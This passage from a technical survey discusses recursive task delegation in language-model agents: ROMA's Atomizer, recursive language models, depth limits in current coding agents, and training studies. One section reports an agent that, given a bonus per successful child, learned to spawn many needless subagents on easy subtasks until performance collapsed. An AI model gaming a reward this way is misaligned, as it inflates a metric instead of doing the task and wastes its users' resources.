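Needing a web search does not by itself trigger a split if one search can supply the answer. In unclear cases, the general rule is to execute the task directly if one executor could reasonably finish it, but creative writing tasks are split when in doubt. The Atomizer returns its decision without an explanation, so it is impossible to tell from a log which condition a task failed.

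These conditions concern the form of the task, not how likely the model is to succeed at it. "Put a clean mug on the desk" involves dependent steps, so it would count as non-atomic even for a model that nearly always completes such tasks. "Find a mug" is harder to classify because its difficulty depends on where the mug is, which the instruction doesn't say. Wording is a better guide for a request such as a story in several chapters, because the request describes much of the story's structure.

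Unnecessary splits can compound. Suppose the Atomizer wrongly splits 10% of simple tasks into three parts each, and makes the same mistake just as often on the parts. A simple task would then produce an average of 1.4 calls to the Atomizer instead of one. If the error rate were above a third, some runs would never end. With 12 parts per split, the most that ROMA's published settings allow, that threshold would be about 8%. In practice, the error rate should fall as the parts get smaller, but the risk of endless splitting is a good reason to add a depth cap. ROMA's published algorithm doesn't have one, although its cost measurements for writing tasks used a depth of 1.

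In those tests, the Atomizer took 3.6 of the 44.7 seconds needed for an average chapter, much less time than a failed attempt at the whole chapter would take. It used 24% of the input tokens, a large share for a decision that fits in two short fields.

The paper does not measure how often the Atomizer is right. It does report benchmark scores for the underlying model, GLM-4.6, with search but without ROMA, and comparing these with ROMA's scores gives a hint.

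| Benchmark | Type of question | GLM-4.6 with search | ROMA with GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 91.9% | 93.9% |
| FRAMES | Questions that combine several Wikipedia pages | 71.2% | 82.3% |
| SEAL-0 | Questions with conflicting web evidence | 14.5% | 45.9% |

ROMA helped most where the model alone did worst, and it did no harm on simple questions. Its developers say that it sends SimpleQA questions directly to a search executor, with no extra overhead. The scores are consistent with this, but they would also be consistent with ROMA splitting many simple questions unnecessarily and still answering them correctly. Counting the SimpleQA questions that the Atomizer split would show which happened. The developers acknowledge that the Atomizer and planner can fail, which can produce redundant branches or leave out part of the goal.

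Ordinary run logs can show only one of the Atomizer's two possible mistakes. If the Atomizer calls a task atomic and the executor fails, it may have stopped too early. If it splits a task that one executor could have handled, the log doesn't show the mistake, because no executor tried the whole task. To measure both, researchers would have to run the executor on every subtask, including those the Atomizer splits, and compare the results with its decisions. The same experiment could test whether asking a model to predict its own success works better than checking the form of the task.

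### Choosing between two kinds of call

An RLM with a limit above one level makes a different decision. Once the parent has chosen to delegate a part, it must also choose how much the sub-call will be able to do. It does so by picking one of the two functions that Zhang and colleagues provide:

- `llm_query` sends a prompt to a plain model, which can read about 500,000 characters. The instructions recommend it for simple parts, such as summarizing a passage or answering a question about one chunk.
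- `rlm_query` takes a text and a question and starts a complete RLM. The instructions reserve it for more complex parts and warn that it is slower and more expensive.

A simplified program might use both:

```
label  = llm_query("Label this question: " + line)
themes = rlm_query(documents[500:1000], "What are the key themes?")
```

The first call needs one short judgement. The second covers 500 documents, so the new session may have to write code to divide them and send pieces to further calls. The prompt contains an example much like this one, but also four that use only `llm_query`, which could make models more likely to choose the plain call. The paper doesn't report how often the models chose each function, so we can't tell from its scores whether they chose well.

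The parent often has to choose how to handle a part before reading it, when it may have only the text's length and a short printed sample. It also tends to make one choice for many parts, because the function call is inside a loop. If a loop sends 100 batches to `llm_query`, a difficult batch is handled the same way as an easy one unless the code checks the answers. ADaPT, by contrast, decides again after every attempt.

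`rlm_query` falls back to `llm_query` at the depth limit, so under a limit of two levels, a nested session can make only plain calls, whichever function it uses. The prompt mentions the fallback but not how many levels remain, so a nested session could call `rlm_query` to divide a large text and get only a plain call.

On BrowseComp-Plus, 500 documents contain at least 3 million tokens, or around 12 million characters. That is more than 20 times the capacity the prompt gives for a plain model, so the prompt's example call would fail if a session made it at the depth limit. Smaller texts would fit, but the plain model would have to read them straight through without code.

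The software released by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab as *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)* (2026) still has this choice. Version 0.1.3 also has a batched form of each function, so one line of code can start many nested sessions in parallel. This should reduce waiting time, but it makes a wrong choice more expensive because the program applies it to the whole batch.

### Depth limits in current agents

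Widely used agents also have depth limits, with defaults ranging from one level to five. The table covers Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run tasks through subagents. The Codex settings are from mid-2026.

| Agent | Default limit, in delegation levels | Can users change it? | Another default limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 | Yes | 20 subagents running at once |
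| Codex | 1 | Yes | 6 agent threads open at once |
| OpenClaw | 5, if the main session counts as zero | Yes, from 1 to 5 | 5 active children per agent |

These defaults don't show where accuracy peaks. OpenAI's *Subagents*, in the Codex documentation, recommends keeping the limit at one unless the user specifically needs recursive delegation. It warns that a higher limit can make behavior less predictable and turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of delegation, which use more tokens, time and computing resources. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation describes a case for a second level, in which a reviewer subagent finds several possible problems and starts a separate verifier for each one.

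A depth limit alone does little to control cost if each agent can have many children. Five children per agent and five levels would allow 3,905 subagents at once, although OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* notes that a global limit on concurrent work also applies. Claude Code limits how many subagents can run at once but not how many a session can start in total, so a long session could become expensive without exceeding the depth or concurrency limit.

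Systems also differ in what they do at the depth limit. ADaPT gives up on the step, while an RLM silently substitutes a plain call. Claude Code normally removes the delegation tool from a subagent at the limit, so the subagent has to do the work itself and return a summary. OpenClaw also removes the tools for starting and managing children. Removing the tool is probably safer than a silent fallback, because the agent can plan around what it can do. It also prevents an agent at the bottom of the tree from passing on its whole task again, the failure that Zhu and colleagues often found in their logs.

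Either the user or the model can decide whether to delegate. According to the mid-2026 documentation, Codex starts subagents only when the user explicitly asks. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a newer "proactive" mode that lets Codex delegate on its own, for example when a task matches the description of a specialized agent. The depth limit still applies in that mode.

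By default, Claude Code lets the model decide whether to delegate, based on the user's request, the current context and a short description of each available subagent. Anthropic advises users to keep work in the main conversation when its phases share a lot of context, and to delegate when the work is self-contained and a summary of the result is enough. This advice depends on whether a task can be separated cleanly, whereas ADaPT's rule depends on whether it is too hard to do directly, so the two can conflict. For example, a difficult bug may be hard to delegate because it depends on details from the whole conversation, while a simple search through log files is easy to delegate and would otherwise fill the parent's context with text that is no longer needed.

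## Whether instruction and training change the effect of depth

Instruction and training can both change how much a system gains from delegation. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that giving a small model the option to delegate raised its success rate by only 3 to 4 percentage points on two benchmarks. After training, delegating agents beat single agents by 36 points on one benchmark and 13 on the other. The table lists the main interventions. None of these experiments compares results with and without the intervention at more than one depth limit, so it is unclear whether instruction or training also changes the best number of levels.

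| Intervention | Model | Levels permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Warning against too many sub-calls | Qwen3-Coder | 1 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-5 | 1 |
| Hints on how to split a problem | GPT-5.2 | 1 |
| Tips for each type of task | GPT-5-mini, GLM 4.6 and others | 1 |
| Training on another model's RLM runs | Qwen3-8B | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning as an RLM | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 1 |
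| Imitating a recursive search | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters, and a tiny transformer | As many as the search needs |
| Reinforcement learning at every level | Qwen3, 4 and 30 billion parameters | 2 to 6 in training, up to 12 in tests |
| The same, with self-written success criteria | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 3 |

### Warnings and worked examples

Zhang and colleagues originally wrote their RLM prompt for GPT-5, and it strongly encouraged sub-calls. With the same prompt, Qwen3-Coder tried to make a sub-call for everything, which led to thousands of them on basic tasks. The researchers therefore added a warning that sub-calls are expensive and an instruction to cover around 200,000 characters in each.

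The warning may have been too weak. Its example recommends splitting 1,000 lines into chunks of five, which takes 200 sub-calls, although 1,000 lines of an OOLONG list are only about 100,000 characters and would fit in a single sub-call. The version for the smaller Qwen3-8B suggests chunks of 50 to 100 lines. Even with the warning, Qwen3-Coder made hundreds of sub-calls in some logged runs. Zhang and colleagues don't report scores without the warning, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

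One experiment varied the worked examples in GPT-5's prompt on OOLONG and classified the first way the model tried to split each task. Examples of complete recursive language model (RLM) runs greatly improved both the first split and the final score, even when the examples were unrelated to the task. GPT-5 often recovered from a bad first split, but the first split still affected the result.

An unrelated example doesn't show how to divide an OOLONG list, so it must help by showing how to work with the REPL and sub-calls in general. In the depth ablation, the prompt for deeper limits has only one example of a sub-call that starts a nested session. If examples matter as much at the second level as at the first, the models may have used the second level badly because they had too few examples of it. Adding more nested examples at a limit of two would be an easy way to test this.

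### Hints for long reasoning problems

LongCoT-mini is a benchmark of problems made of smaller problems that depend on each other's answers. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on it both by itself and as an RLM with one level, each with and without hints on how to split the problems. The table gives the percentage solved.

| System | Overall | Math | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
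|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Plain model with hints | 28.6 | 37.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
| RLM | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| RLM with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Without hints, the RLM scored higher overall, but its math score fell from 26% to 5.6% and its computer science score from 40.4% to 11%. The root model was probably trying to solve everything itself, since the hints include a warning that thinking harder in the REPL scores about zero. With hints, the math score rose to 32% and the computer science score to 46%.

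The hints describe a complete procedure:

1. One sub-call copies out the smaller problems and lists which depend on which, without solving any.
2. The root sends out every problem whose inputs are known, in parallel, and includes those inputs in the instructions.
3. It checks each answer before using it, for instance by asking a second sub-call.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no problems are left, then assembles the final answer from the stored results.

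The root may not do any math itself. A chain of ten dependent problems takes ten rounds this way but only one level of delegation, much like the loop that solves nested logical expressions from the inside out. So dependence between subtasks alone is not a reason to allow more levels.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from better splitting, because the hints also added checks and retries. They were also specific to this kind of problem, so people had again worked out much of the split in advance. In math, the plain model with hints solved 37%, five points more than the RLM with hints, though the plain model's hints left out the instructions for sub-calls. In logic, the same advice cut the plain model's score by almost two thirds, perhaps because it had to carry out the whole procedure in a single chain of thought. The experiment didn't include a version with a REPL but no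 sub-calls, so it can't show how much of the RLM's large lead in logic and chess comes from delegation.

### The same advice can help one model and hurt another

Prime Intellect tested task-specific tips on several models, again with one level of recursion. On DeepDive's research questions, GPT-5-mini without tips did worse as an RLM than as a plain model. Tips to break the question into smaller ones and research them through parallel sub-calls removed this disadvantage. The same tips hurt GLM 4.6. Its RLM score was nearly double its plain-model score without the tips, but just over half the plain-model score with them. Although it was instructed to use sub-calls extensively, it stopped doing so.

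On math problems, GPT-5-mini scored lower as an RLM than with an ordinary Python tool, even though it could have ignored the RLM's extra features and worked the same way. A tip to use sub-calls for reasoning steps didn't help. Each score comes from only 50 prompts, so the smaller effects could be noise, but the GLM result is a good reason not to assume that a prompt tuned on one model will suit another. A depth ablation that uses one prompt for every model partly measures how well each model responds to that prompt.

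Prime Intellect reads these results as evidence that models use the RLM badly for lack of practice, and expects training to fix this.

### Training only the root

Zhang and colleagues made the first trained RLM, RLM-Qwen3-8B, by having a small model imitate a larger one.

1. Qwen3-Coder worked through 750 tasks from LongBenchPro, a collection unrelated to their test benchmarks. It acted as the root, while Qwen3-8B answered the sub-calls. This produced 2,250 runs.
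2. They discarded runs that scored zero or ended after one turn, which left 1,072.
3. They turned each of the root's turns into a training example, with the history so far as the input and the root's next output as the target. They dropped turns too long for Qwen3-8B and used a program to repair common mistakes, such as misused final-answer markers.
4. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the result, which took 48 GPU-hours.

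The training targeted only the root's behavior because a sub-call in a one-level RLM is an ordinary request, such as labelling some questions, which a general-purpose model can already handle. The root has the harder task of writing code to explore the input and identifying when a sub-call is useful.

Across the four main benchmarks, the trained model scored a median of 28% higher as an RLM than the untrained Qwen3-8B in relative terms, so a score of 20 would become about 26. Its runs were also more than three times faster, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to better decisions and fewer mistakes. They also say it approaches plain GPT-5 on three tasks, but that is not a demanding comparison because plain GPT-5 scored close to zero on two of the four.

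A second experiment used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat its more successful behavior on practice tasks. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model practiced on MRCRv2, which requires counting and reproducing repeated pieces of text in a long input. The training inputs had 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and two target passages. After 150 training steps, the model had also improved on inputs of 512,000 to 1 million tokens with eight targets. Code can do much of the searching and counting in this task, so the model may have learned to use the REPL better rather than to delegate better.

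Both experiments used one level, so they can't show whether training changes the best depth. There is some reason to expect it to, since a nested session does the same job as a root on a smaller piece of the input, and training made roots less error-prone. In the worked example with errors, more reliable splits and merges moved peak accuracy to a deeper level. Running RLM-Qwen3-8B and the untrained model at depth limits of one, two and three would test this.

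### Imitating a recursive search

Yang and colleagues trained models on a procedure that can go many levels deep, as in Recursion of Thought. Their first task was satisfiability (SAT), which means deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can be assigned values that meet every condition in a list. The root picks a variable, assumes it is true and passes the simplified problem to a new call. If that call returns "no", the root tries false instead. Each call fixes one more variable, so the training problems, which had at most 15 variables, needed at most 15 levels.

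They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on easy and medium puzzles and tested it on 100 puzzles of each difficulty. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 69.9% | 55.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 88.0% | 64.8% | 51.4% |
| Recursive model, trained | 98% | 95% | 64% |

The hard score is nearly three standard errors above guessing, which suggests that some of what the model learned carried over to longer puzzles. But the other models weren't trained on this procedure, so the table doesn't separate the effect of recursion from the effect of training.

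In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues trained three copies of a tiny transformer to decide which player can force a win from a given position in 4×4 Go. All three learned from the same searches. The first model wrote each search in a single context. The second (PENCIL) also used a single context but could erase steps it had finished. The third opened a new context for each position it examined. The first two columns show the share of searches that each model reproduced correctly.

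| Method | Similar searches | Longer searches than in training | Longest context, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single context | 73.4% | 1.0% | 16,356 |
| Single context with erasing | 71.0% | 5.6% | 595 |
| Recursive | 91.8% | 38.5% | 54 |

On similar searches, all three named the right winner at least 96% of the time, so recursion mainly improved the steps leading to the answer. Recursion helped much more on longer searches. Varying the depth limit would reveal little, because the procedure fixes how many levels each search needs, and a lower limit would cut the search off.

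### Training agents at every level

Gandhi and colleagues, whose crafting agent succeeded on recipes nested more deeply than those in its training, used reinforcement learning on whole trees of agents. In their method, each agent earns a reward for completing its own subtask, whatever happens at the root. The method also gives each level of the tree equal weight, because otherwise the many agents at the crowded levels would dominate the training. After 100 training steps on recipes nested four to six deep, both choices had clearly helped:

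| | Reward for own subtask | Root's reward for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Levels weighted equally | 89% | 79% |
| No weighting | 75% | 61% |

Training can cause excess delegation as well as correct it. When an agent received a bonus that grew with the number of its children that succeeded, it learned to launch more and more of them on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate collapsed after about 40 steps. A bonus based on the share of children that succeeded avoided this.

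The trained agents used different depths on different tasks. On OOLONG's game transcripts, the limit was two levels, but nearly all successful runs used one. This fits the argument that such tasks need only one round of splitting. On DeepDive, where the limit was four, the recursive agent solved 40% of 50 questions and the single agent 24%, a difference of 1.7 standard errors. The questions that only the recursive agent solved had an average maximum depth of 4, so practically all of those runs reached the limit. Those questions may have needed that depth, or the agent may have kept delegating because it was stuck. Rerunning the recursive agent at limits of two, three and five would show whether the deeper levels were useful.

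In one try, the recursive agent solved 88% of the crafting recipes nested seven to nine deep, with about half as many steps as a trained single agent. The single agent solved 48% even when it got 25 tries and only the best one counted, so extra attempts don't explain the recursive agent's gain. On the easy task of finding a single email that answers a question, the recursive agent learned faster at first but ended up no better than the single agent.

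### Teaching agents to judge delegated work

Lyu and colleagues used the same kind of crafting task and a game in which several agents share a kitchen and its tools. The depth limit was three levels throughout.

| 4-billion-parameter Qwen model | Crafting | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, untrained | 23.1% | 13.0% |
| Delegating, untrained | 26.4% | 16.8% |
| Single agent, trained | 33.1% | 38.9% |
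| Delegating, trained with Gandhi and colleagues' method | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| Delegating, trained with their own method | 74.3% | 65.1% |

Before training, delegation lowered success from 79% to 74% on easy crafting tasks and from 25% to 13% on medium kitchen tasks, drops that don't show in the averages. After training with either method, delegating agents solved about 99% of the easy crafting tasks and 85% of the medium kitchen tasks.

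In Lyu and colleagues' method, a parent writes a short list of success criteria before its child starts, and the same model later scores the child's work against the list to set the child's reward. A separate part of the training, which teaches the model to write criteria that rank verified successes above failures, raised success by 2.6 points on the crafting tasks and 9.2 on the kitchen tasks. Better self-checking could also help systems like ADaPT, which stop splitting a task when they wrongly mark it as successful. But when the trained agents used their criteria to pick the better of two attempts at each subtask, kitchen success rose by only 2.4 points, less than the variation between runs.

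Another reward credits each delegation in a successful run with the share of the tree's leaves below it. Lyu and colleagues intend this to favor delegations that handle much of the work. But under their formula, a root that hands its entire task to one child gets full credit, while a root that splits the task evenly among three children gets a third for each delegation. The reward could therefore encourage agents to pass tasks on unchanged, although the depth limit keeps such chains short. The reward raised success on the hardest kitchen tasks from 5% to 23% and barely changed the crafting average.

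Both studies trained the same model on medium recipes with Gandhi and colleagues' method, but tested it with different depth limits. It solved 88% of hard recipes with up to 12 levels, and 70% in Lyu and colleagues' rerun with up to three. The higher limit may have helped, but the rerun also allowed each agent fewer steps and may have used different recipes. Lyu and colleagues' own training method reached 79% with the same three-level limit, so changing the training closed about half of the gap without extra depth. If their hard recipes are also nested seven to nine deep, three levels are enough for most of them, presumably because one agent can craft several layers of a recipe itself.
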